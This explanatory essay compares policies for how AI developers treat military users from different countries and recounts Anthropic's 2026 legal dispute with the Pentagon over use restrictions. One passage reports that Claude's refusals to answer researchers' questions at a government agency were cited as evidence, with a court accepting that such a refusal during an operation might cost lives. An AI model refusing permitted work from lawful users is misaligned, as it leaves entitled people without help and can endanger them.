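| User | No help with attacks on any armed force | Help only one's own state and its allies | Treat all lawful users equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile engineer at an American developer | Refuse | Help | Help |
| Ukrainian drone engineer | Refuse | Help, if Ukraine counts as an ally | Help |
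| Russian drone engineer | Refuse | Refuse | Help, if Russian law decides |
| Chinese engineer working on torpedo defences | Perhaps help | Refuse | Help, if Chinese law decides |
| Iranian scholar of naval history | Help | Refuse, if the rule works by region | Help |

A rule against helping anyone attack armed forces is the easiest to explain, and the developer doesn't have to judge who is right in a war. But it favours whichever side already has more weapons and engineers. It also applies to a country under invasion, which has to attack the invading army to defend itself. The rule would hardly affect a state that can build its own models.

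Favouring one's own state and allies avoids helping an enemy and fits how export law already works. This policy also lets a developer cooperate closely with a government that knows what foreign weapons programmes lack. But if other countries' developers did the same, Chinese companies would help China's army and refuse America's, and countries on neither side would have good reason to distrust both. Allies can't entirely rely on the policy either, as the June order showed.

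Treating all lawful users equally is the best rule for scholars and reporters, because where they live doesn't matter. For weapons work, the rule's effect depends on whose law defines "lawful". A Russian engineer who designs drones for his defence ministry breaks no Russian law, so a chatbot developer that went by local law would help both sides build weapons. If the developer went by its own country's law instead, that country's export rules would bring back the preference for allies.

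In practice, developers mix these rules. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies both ban weapons work, so, read literally, they treat the Ukrainian and Russian engineers the same. But Anthropic's regional policy excludes China, Russia and Iran, which is much closer to favouring one's own side. Anthropic also negotiated separate terms with the Pentagon for a contract worth up to $200 million.

Those terms led to a dispute over how far a developer should help even its own state. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that Anthropic barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. After talks failed in February 2026, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August that the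 designation was illegal retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

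The case also shows that safeguards can harm a lawful military user. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the court accepted that a refusal during an operation might lead to deaths. A Ukrainian crew would face the same danger and have much less power to negotiate.

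Equal treatment makes sense for translation, research and ordinary programming, where refusals stop few spies and affect many other people. But a developer can't avoid choosing sides when the software guides a weapon, and trusted access at least makes the choice explicit. The developer should publish which states' forces and suppliers can apply, who decides, and how rejected applicants can appeal. A Ukrainian engineer could then find out before an attack whether the chatbot will help him, and a neutral government could decide whether to depend on it.
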